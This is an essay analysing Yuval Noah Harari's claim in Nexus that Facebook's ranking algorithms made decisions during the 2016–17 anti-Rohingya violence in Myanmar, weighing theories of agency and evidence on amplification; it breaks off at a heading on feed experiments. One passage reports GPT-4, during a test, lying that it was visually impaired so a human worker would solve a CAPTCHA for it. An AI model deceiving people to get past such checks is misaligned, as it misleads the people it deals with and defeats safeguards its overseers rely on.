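# Yuval Noah Harari's argument in Nexus that algorithms are decision-making agents

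## What Nexus says about Facebook in Myanmar

In *Nexus*, a 2024 book on how people have used information to organise themselves, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that Facebook's algorithms made consequential decisions of their own during the anti-Rohingya violence in Myanmar in 2016–17. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in a mostly Buddhist country, and the violence drove hundreds of thousands of them abroad. Harari sees the episode as an early sign that power is moving from humans to machines that can make decisions without them.

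Harari took his doctorate at Oxford, has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and became known for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. *Nexus* has three parts. The first covers human networks, from the stories that bound early bands together to church bureaucracies and Stalin's police state. The second covers computers, and the third covers what democracies, dictatorships and rival power blocs might do about them. Harari writes that information sometimes describes the world accurately and sometimes doesn't, but "it always connects". He rejects what he calls the naive view, that more information brings people closer to the truth and so to wisdom. His main example is the Bible, which he thinks gets epidemics and human origins badly wrong but which still joined billions of people into religions that could build temples and wage wars. An information network (his term for people,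 and now computers, connected by the information they exchange) can therefore gain power from false information.

Harari discusses Myanmar in chapter 6, "The New Members: How Computers Are Different from Printing Presses", which opens part two. He calls every earlier invention a tool because people made the decisions about its use. Knives and bombs, he points out in the prologue, do not choose their victims. He calls AI an agent because it can process information and make decisions by itself. To show that this difference has already changed history, he prefers cases from the 2010s, which are old enough to allow some perspective. His outline of the book names one, the role of social media algorithms in "instigating ethnic violence" in Myanmar.

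### The events

The Rohingya have lived for centuries in what is now Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Successive governments have held that they are Bengali immigrants who arrived in the twentieth century, and Myanmar's law denies them citizenship. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*, the first of four long essays on the company's record there, describes this history alongside the internet's late and sudden arrival. The army had ruled since 1962 and began to loosen its control in 2011. A SIM card cost the equivalent of $2,000 in 2009, $250 in 2012 and $1.50 in 2014. By Kissane's figures, mobile phone adoption rose from under 0.25 per cent of the population in 2011 to more than 90 per cent in 2017.

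For most of these new users, the internet meant Facebook. The Norwegian operator Telenor let its customers use Facebook without paying for the data, while other sites used up their credit. Kissane retells the field notes of the writer Craig Mod, who met a phone-shop owner in rural Myanmar in 2015. The owner said that nine in ten of his customers wanted Facebook, and that he opened accounts for the half of them who did not know how. The scholar Schissler says Facebook had a de facto monopoly in the years just before 2016. *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (Global Network Initiative, 2018) gives an estimate of 20 million users in a population of 50 million, considerably fewer than the number of people with phones.

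Mass violence against the Rohingya predates 2016. On 28 May 2012 attackers killed a Buddhist woman, Ma Thida Htwe, in a Rakhine village. A newspaper reported the next day that "kalars", a slur for Muslims and South Asians, had raped and murdered her, and photographs of her body began to circulate online. United Nations investigators later doubted both the rape and the killers' reported ethnicity. On 1 June the president's spokesman warned on Facebook that armed "Rohingya terrorists" were crossing the border. Two days later, in a village in southern Rakhine, a nationalist Buddhist group handed out leaflets accusing Muslims of assaulting Buddhist women. The same day, villagers there stopped a bus and beat ten Rohingya men to death. Rohingya rioters in a nearby town then killed Buddhist villagers and burned homes.

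The events Harari writes about began four years later, in October 2016, when Rohingya insurgents attacked police posts in northern Rakhine. They attacked again on a larger scale in August 2017. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, in which soldiers and some Buddhist civilians killed, raped and looted. Amnesty International (2022) calls the 2017 campaign ethnic cleansing, and Schissler notes that a UN fact-finding mission concluded it warranted prosecution for genocide.

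Estimates of the number of people who fled are fairly close. American Scientist's *Technology has Social Consequences* gives almost 700,000 from August 2017 onward, and Kissane gives about three-quarters of a million by March 2018. The death toll is much less certain. The lowest specific figure, in the newsletter 20 Minutes into the Future's *How Facebook helped kill 6,700 people in one month*, is more than 6,700 for August and September 2017. American Scientist says the death toll could be in the tens of thousands. The figures differ partly because the lower one covers only the worst weeks.

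### Two monks and a newspaper editor

Harari describes Facebook's part in this through two Buddhist monks. One, Ashin Wirathu, went to prison in 2003 for sermons inciting violence against Muslims. The government released him in a mass amnesty in January 2012, and by Kissane's account he then took the country's extremist Buddhist movement online, especially to Facebook. In the passage reprinted in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari writes that Facebook's algorithms repeatedly recommended Wirathu's posts to hundreds of thousands of people.

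The other man is the abbot Vithuddha, who took more than eight hundred Muslims into his monastery. When rioters surrounded it and demanded that he hand over the Muslims, he reminded the crowd of Buddhist teaching on compassion. He later told an interviewer that he had said they would have to kill him as well.

Both men spoke for Buddhism, and people might have shared either man's message, but Harari argues that the two messages did not compete on even terms. He calls the algorithms "the kingmakers" in the online contest for attention between men like these. He says they chose what to put at the top of a user's news feed, which content to promote, and which groups to suggest that the user join. Only the first is strictly the work of a feed-ranking algorithm, the software that chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. Suggesting a group is a different operation, since it can expose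 a user to a whole stream of new posts, but Harari uses "the algorithms" to cover all three.

Harari likens Facebook's algorithms to newspaper editors rather than to printing presses or radio sets. A press reproduces whatever the printer puts into it, and a radio set plays whatever the station transmits. Neither affects which text or broadcast a person encounters first. A newspaper editor writes few of the stories but determines what readers see by putting one item on the front page and dropping another. Harari writes that in 2016–17 Facebook's algorithms were making "active and fateful decisions by themselves".

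Harari argues that the algorithms, like an editor choosing a front page, could have chosen differently. They could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but he writes that "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories". Including cooking classes widens the claim, because it means the alternative to a bad monk's sermon didn't have to be a good monk's sermon. Any harmless content would do, and a platform with millions of users had plenty of it.

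Harari does not suggest that anyone at Facebook asked the algorithms to promote hatred. According to SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, he argues that the company wanted engagement, meaning measurable user actions such as liking, commenting, sharing and watching, and that the algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage produced more of it than moderation or compassion did. Harari regards finding this method of reaching a goal set by people as the machine's own contribution. In his prologue, he illustrates the problem with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop before the workshop floods.

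SuperSummary quotes chapter 6 of Nexus as stating that the algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" inflammatory content. The phrase, which readers may take to be Harari's, comes from Amnesty International's 2022 report on Meta, Facebook's parent company. The technology writer Werdmuller reposted a news passage that quotes it. Harari relies on other people's investigations for the facts of what the platform did, but the interpretation is his own.

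### Facebook's admission of 2018

Alongside his own account, Harari quotes a statement by Facebook. On 5 November 2018 the company published an assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which it had commissioned from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy. BSR had interviewed Facebook employees and, between May and September of that year, 60 people in Myanmar. Facebook paid for the assessment, and BSR kept editorial control. In the accompanying post, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at Facebook, reported BSR's conclusion that the company had not done enough to help prevent its platform "from being used to foment division and incite offline violence". He added that Facebook agreed it could and should do more. Harari quotes the line as an acknowledgement about 2016–17,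 but Warofka wrote "prior to this year", which also covers earlier years.

The same year, Facebook also admitted to having been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate", according to The Dominion Post (2021). A documentary maker had already raised the problem with the company in 2013, a doctoral student in 2014, and a technology entrepreneur in 2015, in a presentation at its headquarters.

Harari finds the November statement inadequate because of how it is worded. It describes other people using the platform to foment division and incite violence, and faults Facebook only for not stopping them. He argues that this wording makes the company guilty at most of omission, through poor moderation of what users wrote, and shifts most of the responsibility to the users. It leaves out anything the algorithms did. *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), by the consultancy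 BSR, gives the same account, describing "a minority of users" trying to use Facebook for violent and anti-democratic ends.

The distinction has practical consequences. A company that has only failed to moderate can fix the problem by moderating more, but hiring more reviewers won't solve the problem if the company's own algorithms have been promoting incendiary posts. Much of Warofka's post is about moderation. Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, against a target of at least 100 by the end of the year. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the country and found 63 per cent of them proactively, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017.

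Warofka did say something about distribution, which Harari's summary of the admission leaves out. Warofka wrote that Facebook would reduce the reach of violent and dehumanising material while staff reviewed it, and that it planned to do the same to posts by people and Pages in Myanmar that published "spammy or sensational" content. The following June, Facebook's *Understanding Social Media and Conflict* (2019) announced product changes meant to limit virality, the rapid spread of a post from user to user. So by 2018 Facebook was treating reach as something it could reduce. Harari wanted the company to admit that its own systems had earlier increased reach, and Warofka nowhere wrote this. Such amplification, the extra reach that a platform's own ranking or recommendations give to a post, is the core of Harari's charge.

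### Three claims in one passage

Harari moves quickly from the monks to the future of humanity, making several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

Harari holds that Facebook's algorithms made decisions, meaning that they chose among alternatives and no person at Facebook made the choice. SuperSummary reports that he separates intelligence from consciousness and thinks a machine can pursue goals and make decisions without feeling anything.

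The word "fateful" adds a causal claim with two parts, which Harari tends not to separate. For the claim to be true, the recommendations must have changed what people in Myanmar read and believed, and those changes must then have affected what soldiers and mobs did to the Rohingya. "Kingmakers" covers only the first part, while "instigating", the very strong verb he uses in the prologue, covers both.

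Early in chapter 6, Harari writes that for the first time in history "power is shifting away from humans and toward something else". In the prologue, he describes this shift as already under way in the years since 2016. GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* reports that he told a New York audience that no earlier technology could take power away from people. Myanmar is one of his main examples, and The Spectator's *Yuval Noah Harari's latest book constructs entire dystopian futures* remarks on how much the book goes on to build on it.

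A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. If Facebook's recommendations did a great deal to bring on the killing but the software decided nothing in any serious sense, responsibility falls on the managers and engineers who set its goal and left it running. It is also possible that the algorithms did make decisions but the army would have emptied northern Rakhine anyway. Even if the algorithms made decisions that led to deaths, the company could still rewrite the ranking whenever it chose, so it is fair to ask who had the power.

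## Whether a feed-ranking algorithm makes decisions

Harari's claim that Facebook's algorithms decided to spread hatred rests on his distinction between tools, whose uses people decide, and agents, which can make decisions and produce ideas by themselves. He told the journalist Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that people decide what a printing press prints and which cities an atom bomb destroys, whereas an AI can start to choose the books and the cities itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

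Harari used looser vocabulary in September 2023, a year before *Nexus* came out, when he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" at a London festival (Fortune, 2023). In *Nexus* he says it is not a tool, but his test is the same, and ordinary English partly supports it. People already say that a bank's software decided to refuse them a loan, and Harari lists mortgages, hiring and prison sentences in his prologue as matters that computers decide about us.

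Knowt's *How Computers are Diff From Printing Presses*, a set of student notes on chapter 6, explains Harari's distinction between intelligence, which is the ability to achieve goals, and consciousness, which is subjective experience. A chess program can therefore pursue checkmate intelligently without enjoying the win, and Facebook's algorithms could promote attacks on the Rohingya without hating anyone. Harari can accept a sceptic's objection that software only simulates thought, because the post it selects still appears at the top of the feed.

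Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Anything that processes information by itself and selects among alternatives in pursuit of a goal makes decisions.
2. Pursuing a goal in this way takes intelligence but not consciousness.
3. In 2016–17 Facebook's algorithms selected posts and groups from among many alternatives, in pursuit of engagement.
4. No person made those selections or told the algorithms to favour hateful material. The algorithms learned to favour it from what users did.
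5. The algorithms therefore made decisions of their own, and were agents rather than tools.

### How a feed ranks posts

Someone who opens Facebook could see any of hundreds of recent posts by friends, groups and Pages. In outline, a feed-ranking algorithm gives each post a score and sorts the posts by score. To calculate the score, it predicts how likely this user is to like the post, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that expresses how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results.

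The real system was far messier. According to an essay republished by Her Agenda, the algorithm takes in more than a hundred thousand signals, some common to all users and others specific to one user and their friends, and engineers kept adding layers of commands to its code. But a small example with invented numbers is enough to show what people and the software each contribute to the result.

Suppose the candidates for the top place in a user's feed are a monk's sermon on compassion and a rumour about a Muslim shopkeeper. The system predicts that the user is more likely to like the sermon but more likely to comment on or share the rumour.

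| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sermon | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Rumour | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

If all three reactions count equally, the sermon ranks first. But managers might make a comment worth five likes and a share worth ten, perhaps because comments and shares bring other people back to the site. The sermon then scores 0.10 + (5 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.25. The rumour scores 0.04 + (5 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.39 and ranks first, although neither the posts nor the user has changed. If a like is worth 1, a comment *c* and a share *s*, the rumour ranks first whenever 2*c* + *s* is greater than 6. If comments and shares have the same weight, this happens when each is worth more than two likes.

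People choose these weights, and people chose to score posts by engagement. In 2017, for example, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as worth five likes, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post in 2021.

The system learns the probabilities without anyone choosing them. Each time it shows someone a post, it records what the person does and adjusts its predictions to fit. After many such adjustments, it may give high share probabilities to posts that resemble earlier rumours, even though nobody wrote a rule about rumours. The learned probabilities can also change the order of posts. Suppose a second user rarely comments on rumours or shares them, so the system estimates a probability of 0.005 for each action. With weights of 1, 5 and 10, the rumour's score falls to 0.115. If the sermon's numbers stay the same, this user sees the sermon first. No manager at Facebook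 would have chosen this difference between the two users' feeds, or even known about it.

To this extent the mechanism supports Harari. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage," he told Gardels, and the example doesn't require any such instruction. But he also said that the AIs discovered that spreading hate, fear and greed was the easiest way to raise engagement, which makes the software sound more strategic than it was. A ranking system of this kind may well pick up what angry posts have in common, but it uses the pattern only to predict reactions. It compares individual posts, such as a rumour and a sermon, for one user at one moment, and never compares a policy of spreading hatred with a policy of spreading kindness. The drift of a whole country's news feeds is the sum of an enormous number of these comparisons between posts.

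Harari writes in *Nexus* that the algorithms decided to spread conspiracy theories, as if that were one of the options they chose between. The spread was the combined result of many separate rankings. A newspaper editor can adopt a line on Muslims and apply it to every front page, whereas Facebook's software only ranked the posts in each individual feed.

### Code and orders

Many readers will feel that the algorithms did what Facebook built them to do, since engineers wrote the code and executives set the goal. Electe's newsletter essay *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* argues that "decisions" is the wrong word, because a model optimises an objective that people choose. In its account, engineers working for a company that sells attention tried many versions and selected for whatever held attention longest, so the software did not discover users' weakness for outrage.

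The essay also uses one of Harari's own historical examples against him. In *Nexus* he describes how printing presses spread the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century witch-hunting manual, and helped turn a fringe fear into a persecution that killed tens of thousands of people. Electe replies that the presses decided nothing, because people wrote the lies, bought the book and acted on it.

That is true of presses, but it doesn't settle whether feed-ranking algorithms make decisions. The printer of the *Malleus* knew which book was on the press. A press more like a feed would have given each customer a different pamphlet, picked by a method it had derived from what earlier customers read to the end. Electe is more convincing about the goal, since Facebook's algorithms did not choose to pursue engagement and could not have given it up.

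According to SuperSummary, Harari answers this kind of objection in chapter 6 by comparing AI with human soldiers, who follow broad orders but still make decisions. For instance, an officer may order a patrol to hold a village but leave a soldier to judge whether someone at the end of the street is a threat. Genes and training also shape what soldiers do, but few people conclude that soldiers make no decisions.

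This answers the claim that a goal supplied by someone else rules out deciding. Neither the officer's order nor the instruction to maximise a weighted sum mentions the particular case, whether the figure in the street or the rumour. Something has to get from the general instruction to the particular act, and for the feed no person did so.

In other respects, the comparison credits the software with abilities it lacks. A soldier can see that an order is leading to a massacre, and can refuse it, report it or desert. Courts convict soldiers who obey plainly criminal orders because they expect soldiers to be able to recognize and refuse them. An algorithm that scores posts by engagement does not include harm in its calculation and cannot object to the way it has been set up to rank posts.

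Harari himself gives evidence for this difference in chapter 8, where, according to the same study guide, he observes that algorithms, unlike human employees, cannot flag a mistaken goal. *AI futures* (2026), a commentary on the book, reports his point that many people raised the alarm over Myanmar but the algorithms did not. A soldier who has discretion over how to carry out an order can normally also question it.

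Another military case, which Harari discussed with Gardels, shows more clearly when a choice belongs to software. Israel's army used AI to pick targets in Gaza, and Harari had heard two accounts of how. In one, officers bombed the targets the AI picked, with very little checking. In the other, the AI drew attention to a building, and analysts reviewed all the evidence before anyone attacked it. He was not sure which to believe, and thought practice had probably varied during the war. The software proposed targets in both accounts, but it makes sense to say it chose them only in the first, because nobody seriously reviewed its proposals before they took effect. Facebook's feed is like the first account. Staff reviewed some posts that users complained about, but nobody checked the order of a user's feed before it appeared.

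Reviewers disagree about how far to follow Harari here. Killian Fox, in the Observer, found the case for autonomous agents strong. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* complains that he "stacks the deck in favor of AI and against human agency". That complaint is mainly about his forecasts, in which machines easily manipulate people, but it also fits some of his sentences about Myanmar. "They decided" refers to the algorithms and doesn't mention whoever set the weights. The chapter as a whole is more balanced. According to Knowt, it also blames extremists, engineers and executives.

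### The thermostat problem

If selecting among alternatives in pursuit of a goal is enough for a decision, then a thermostat makes decisions. It measures a room's temperature and turns the boiler on or off to reach the temperature someone has set. This would contradict Harari's claim that AI is the first technology in history to make decisions, since thermostats have existed since the nineteenth century.

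Harari has a partial reply in a 2024 talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, in which he makes fun of companies that sell "AI" coffee machines. A machine that makes coffee in a pre-programmed way and never learns is not AI, he says, because AIs "are able to learn and change by themselves". Adding learning to the definition excludes the ordinary thermostat and keeps the feed-ranking algorithm, whose predictions changed with every batch of clicks. It also includes thermostats now on sale that learn when a household gets up and goes to bed. Harari could accept these as very limited agents, but then being an agent would not be very significant, and what would matter is how much the agent has to decide.

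Harari suggested a different test to Gardels: "If you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI." But unpredictability can't be sufficient, because dice are also unpredictable.

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He allowed that a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way, and saw no sharp line between it and creatures with richer beliefs. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat is unnecessary, however, because we can predict its behaviour just as easily from its wiring. The approach is useful for Facebook's feed. A monk who wanted an audience in 2016 could not have calculated the feed's rankings, but he could have predicted them well by assuming that the feed "wanted" comments and shares.

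John Searle thought that describing machines this way was only a figure of speech. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, and he mocked the suggestion that thermostats have beliefs. His argument does little to weaken Harari's definition, which doesn't require understanding. But it is a good reason to be careful with Harari's phrase about hate-filled conspiracy theories, because the people who read the posts could recognize the hatred in them, while the software processed each post as a set of signals with a history of reactions.

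Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) probably offers the account of agency that suits Harari best. They call a system an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can learn from experience to change the rules by which it does so. A feed-ranking algorithm that retrains itself on users' behaviour meets the last condition, which a plain thermostat does not.

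Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the level of detail at which one looks. The feed appears to a user to change its own rules, but an engineer reading the training code sees no adaptation, only one fixed rule for updating numbers. Much of the disagreement between Harari and people who say that the algorithm only followed its code comes from looking at the same system at these two levels, and neither side has its facts wrong.

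Deborah Johnson objects to the whole approach. In *Computer Systems* (2006), she argues that computers cannot be moral agents because they have no intentions of their own, and that their purposes come from the people who design and use them. This is plainly correct about the feed's goal of engagement, which Facebook chose. It applies less clearly to the rumour, because nobody at the company intended a particular user to see it. If purposes come only from people, then putting the rumour at the top of the feed served a human purpose that nobody had connected with the rumour.

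In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on the two together. Their simple example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A feed-ranking algorithm meets this low standard, since it makes predictions and has a score to maximise. But List and Pettit write mainly about organisations, and they argue that a company can be an agent too, with views and aims that are not just those of its members.

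If they are right, it may be more accurate to say that Facebook decided what users saw and that its ranking system was the part that made the decisions, much as a loans department decides for a bank. This description keeps Harari's sound point that no human made the selections, but drops the suggestion that the algorithms were acting on their own behalf.

### From feeds to the AI agents of 2026

Harari's definition of an agent also mentions producing ideas, which the feed of 2016–17 did not do. People wrote the sermons and the rumours, and the ranking software could no more add a sentence to them than Gutenberg's press could. It could do very little besides put posts in order. In the simple form described above, it did not plan ahead either. It scored the available posts, sorted them, and began again the next time the user opened the app.

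Harari knows that feeds are a modest example. He told Gardels that social media algorithms are "extremely primitive" and compared the AI of 2024 to an amoeba. In chapter 6 he moves from Facebook to a test of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. According to Knowt, the model was trying to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It sought help from a human worker and pretended to be visually impaired. This is a much better case of a machine deciding something, because the model needed a person's help as an intermediate step and made up a story to get it. Facebook's algorithms had no intermediate steps to choose and could not make anything up.

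AI agents in 2026 routinely choose such steps. An agent asked to fix a bug in a large program breaks the job into parts, runs other software, reads the results and abandons an approach that isn't working. It can continue for hours without a person choosing any of the steps, and it may split the work with other agents. AI has also largely lost the narrowness that Harari described in 2024, when he told Gardels that the AIs of the day were idiots outside their own fields, like AlphaGo, which could play the board game Go but not bake a cookie. The leading models now write software, prove theorems and draft letters.

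The objection about engineers' code is much weaker against these systems, because their developers could not list in advance, even in outline, the steps an agent will take. The systems can also tell a user that an instruction looks mistaken, or refuse it, though they do not do so reliably. The comparison with soldiers therefore fits them much better than it fits the software that ranked posts in Myanmar.

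## How much the algorithms contributed to the violence

Whether the algorithms' decisions were fateful depends on what caused the violence, and there are at least four possible causes. Hatred of the Rohingya was older than Facebook. The army planned the operations and ran its own propaganda. Facebook gave hateful posts a nationwide audience and barely moderated them. Its algorithms may also have amplified those posts. Harari's argument depends on that amplification, because an unranked noticeboard, which nobody would call an agent, could also have carried hatred to millions of people.

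### Older hatred and the army's plans

*How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank New America, argues that Facebook was not a key driver of the violence. The army drove more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and nearly 250,000 in 1991, with the same kinds of killing, torture and rape as in 2017. Offline media vilified the Rohingya for decades, and in 2016 a state-backed newspaper made a veiled reference to them as "detestable human fleas". The worst atrocities of 2017 took place in areas where Rohingya made up as much as 91 per cent of the population, far from most of the people sharing hateful posts, and soldiers following a plan did most of the killing.

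The article is convincing about who carried out the violence, but its claim that the army operated "outside the constraints of public opinion" is less convincing, because the army worked hard to shape that opinion. According to 2018 reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, hundreds of military personnel created troll accounts and fake news and celebrity pages, then filled them with incendiary posts timed for peak viewing. They worked in shifts from bases near the capital.

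*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions over Myanmar, documents part of this operation. It examines activity on 43 Facebook Pages between July and December 2017. The Pages often shared creators, administrators or editors, and often posted from the same IP addresses. Identical material appeared on several of them, sometimes within minutes. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that UN investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech. Of the 43 Pages, 37 had no visible link to the army, and 30 of those carried hate speech. Some covered celebrities and popular culture.

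The IIMM established the army's role, as it set out to do, but did not try to measure amplification. Someone who followed a celebrity Page for gossip could receive the army's propaganda without any algorithm recommending it. The investigators wrote of the network's "potential to reach an audience of millions", which does not establish how many people saw the posts or how the posts reached them.

### Facebook's reach and its moderators

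Facebook's moderation failures are the best documented part of the story. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, puts the number at four by the end of 2015, and estimates that monthly users then rose from a little over 7 million to at least 15 million in 2017. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a way of encoding Burmese letters that other countries did not use, and Warofka acknowledged that this made harmful posts harder to detect automatically and to report.

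Even the United Nations fact-finding mission, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2017, could not get a post removed through Facebook's normal reporting channel. The post called a human rights defender a "national traitor", and commenters were urging people to kill him. The mission reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the rules. A contact at the company got it removed several weeks later, but the mission afterwards found at least 16 copies still circulating.

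The mission's 2018 report called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" (Euronews, 2018). Lawfare's *Facebook’s Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* quotes the mission's finding that hate speech had "significantly contributed" to tension and to a climate in which people might become more receptive to calls for violence. The mission did not trace particular killings to particular posts, but it asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

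In March 2018 the same mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, used a stronger and better-known phrase when he spoke of the "determining role" of social media, as TIME reported. He said that social media had "substantively contributed to the level of acrimony and dissension and conflict". The mission's final report, six months later, used the word "significant" instead. According to a separate TIME article, Facebook's effect on the military campaign was "impossible to quantify" without data that nobody outside the company had.

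All this supports a serious charge against Facebook, but the charge is that the company failed to act, and Harari thinks charges of that kind are too lenient.

### What the investigations found about amplification

The UN mission did not examine the algorithms. Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, later told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how they worked.

BSR, the consultancy Facebook hired, had better access to the company but did not examine the algorithms either. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) noted that the News Feed was "algorithmically ranked" but concentrated on moderation, the law and users' inexperience with the internet. It concluded that the relationship between Facebook posts and offline harm was "not fully understood" and advised the company to research how hate speech spread in Myanmar. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*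 (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the result "anodyne".

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) blamed the algorithms for promoting incitement and concluded that Meta substantially contributed to the abuses. It relied heavily on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, and on earlier press reports about the company's research.

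| Date | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremist groups, in research on German politics | Recommendation tools accounted for 64 per cent of the occasions on which people joined extremist groups |
| July 2019 (date of the comments on it) | Moderation | Facebook acted against about 2 per cent of hate speech |
| 12 August 2019 | Facebook's products in general | An employee blamed virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement for much of the spread of hate speech |
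| 11 December 2019 | Viral posts | Removing predictions of what users would pass on improved Facebook's measures of misinformation and hate |
| 9 March 2020 | Responsibility | Ranking posts makes Facebook at least partly responsible for harm they cause |
| 12 November 2020 | Video in Myanmar | Suggestions produced over 70 per cent of the views of one Wirathu video |

Only the 2016 research predates the mass expulsion, and it was about Germany. The only document in the table about Myanmar came three years after the expulsion. The December 2019 memo is valuable because it reports experiments in which Facebook changed the ranking and observed the results. But its author asked what virality does in places where people already believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups, and answered, "The honest answer is we don't know."

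The figure for Wirathu's video is correct, but it can mislead unless it is compared with the figure for all video in Myanmar. In 2020, two years after Facebook had banned the monk, a team there investigated a complaint about a video of him. Over 70 per cent of its views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook plays or suggests another video when one ends. Chaining is separate from feed ranking. The document that gives this figure also attributes 53 per cent of all video time in the country to chaining, although Amnesty quotes a figure of 40 per cent from it as well. The hateful video therefore seems to have depended on chaining somewhat more than the average video did, but the comparison is rough because one figure counts views and the other counts time.

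The document shows that Facebook's software showed Wirathu's content to people who had not searched for him. It is Amnesty's most direct evidence for Harari's claim that the algorithms promoted the monk, but it does not date from the time of the violence Harari discusses.

Amnesty's evidence from the period comes mostly from witnesses. After riots in Mandalay in 2014, activists persuaded Facebook to issue stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful material. Schissler, who was working in Myanmar at the time, said the algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it to more people. If he was right, this is the clearest example of amplification in the case, because stickers meant to calm people down spread the hateful posts further. An aid worker who lived in Myanmar until 2018 told Amnesty that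 angry reactions seemed to get the highest engagement and that nobody promoting calm was visible in the feed.

The digital rights researcher Victoire Rio found that the army and radical Buddhist groups used clickbait headlines, tagged many accounts in a post and openly asked for likes and shares. They evidently believed that engagement would bring them a bigger audience. Other publishers had a financial incentive to seek engagement. In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles to Myanmar, a scheme that paid publishers a share of advertising revenue. Six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar were legitimate media in 2015, but only two were by 2017 and none by 2018. Clickbait sites had replaced them, and many repeated stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques.

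On this evidence, I think the algorithms more likely than not amplified hatred of the Rohingya before and during the violence, though how much is unknown. Amnesty's "contributed" is also a weaker claim than Harari's "fateful". Under the human rights principles Amnesty applies, a company can contribute to an abuse, and owe the victims a remedy, even if the abuse would have happened anyway.

### Do experts assign Facebook a smaller role?

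The reviewer in The Spectator objected that experts generally think misinformation on Facebook mattered less to the massacres than Harari suggests, but named none of these experts. The reviewer added that people at Facebook chose not to change the recommendation engine or hire enough moderators.

Some specialists do fit the reviewer's description. The New America article says Facebook's failures "weren't the key drivers" of the main violence. In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Schissler (2024) complains that people now treat the causal link between Facebook and the genocide as an established fact. But he thinks researchers have looked too narrowly at posts about the Rohingya and neglected "in-group policing", the pressure that supporters of a genocide put on members of their own group to go along with it. He is not arguing that Facebook mattered little, and including posts that apply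 this pressure could make its role look larger. The UN mission and Amnesty also disagree with the view the reviewer attributes to experts, so the reviewer's "generally" is too strong. It would be fairer to say that many experts give Facebook a significant role, but hardly any have measured the role of its algorithms.

The few quantitative studies point to a small effect or none. Tähtinen (2024), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, compared parts of Myanmar with and without mobile coverage, using coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. She found no general link between access and the probability or intensity of ethnic conflict. The one exception was the Rohingya crisis, where "suggestive evidence" linked access to a slightly higher probability of conflict. Bergren (2017) tested whether the spread of mobile phones led ethnic groups to commit more violence against the state. The results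 only marginally supported this, and the effect more often ran in the opposite direction. That study has little bearing on the Rohingya, since in their case the state committed most of the violence.

Tähtinen's result is the most relevant number available, but it could miss the effect that Harari has in mind. Comparing places picks up local effects, such as a rumour that sets off a mob in a town with a phone signal. If Facebook made the whole country more willing to accept an army campaign, the campaign would take place in northern Rakhine whether or not the villages there had coverage. The comparison also measures all of Facebook's effects together, so it cannot separate the effect of ranking from that of access.

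Raymond Serrato, another researcher, analysed about 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 supporters of Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation. Interactions rose by 200 per cent around 24 and 25 August 2017, when the insurgents attacked for the second time. This shows how quickly hostile users reacted to events, but the spike may have been a result of the conflict rather than a cause.

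### Experiments on feed ranking

Nobody ran a controlled experiment on Facebook's feed in Myanmar and published it. Researchers have since run several in the United States.

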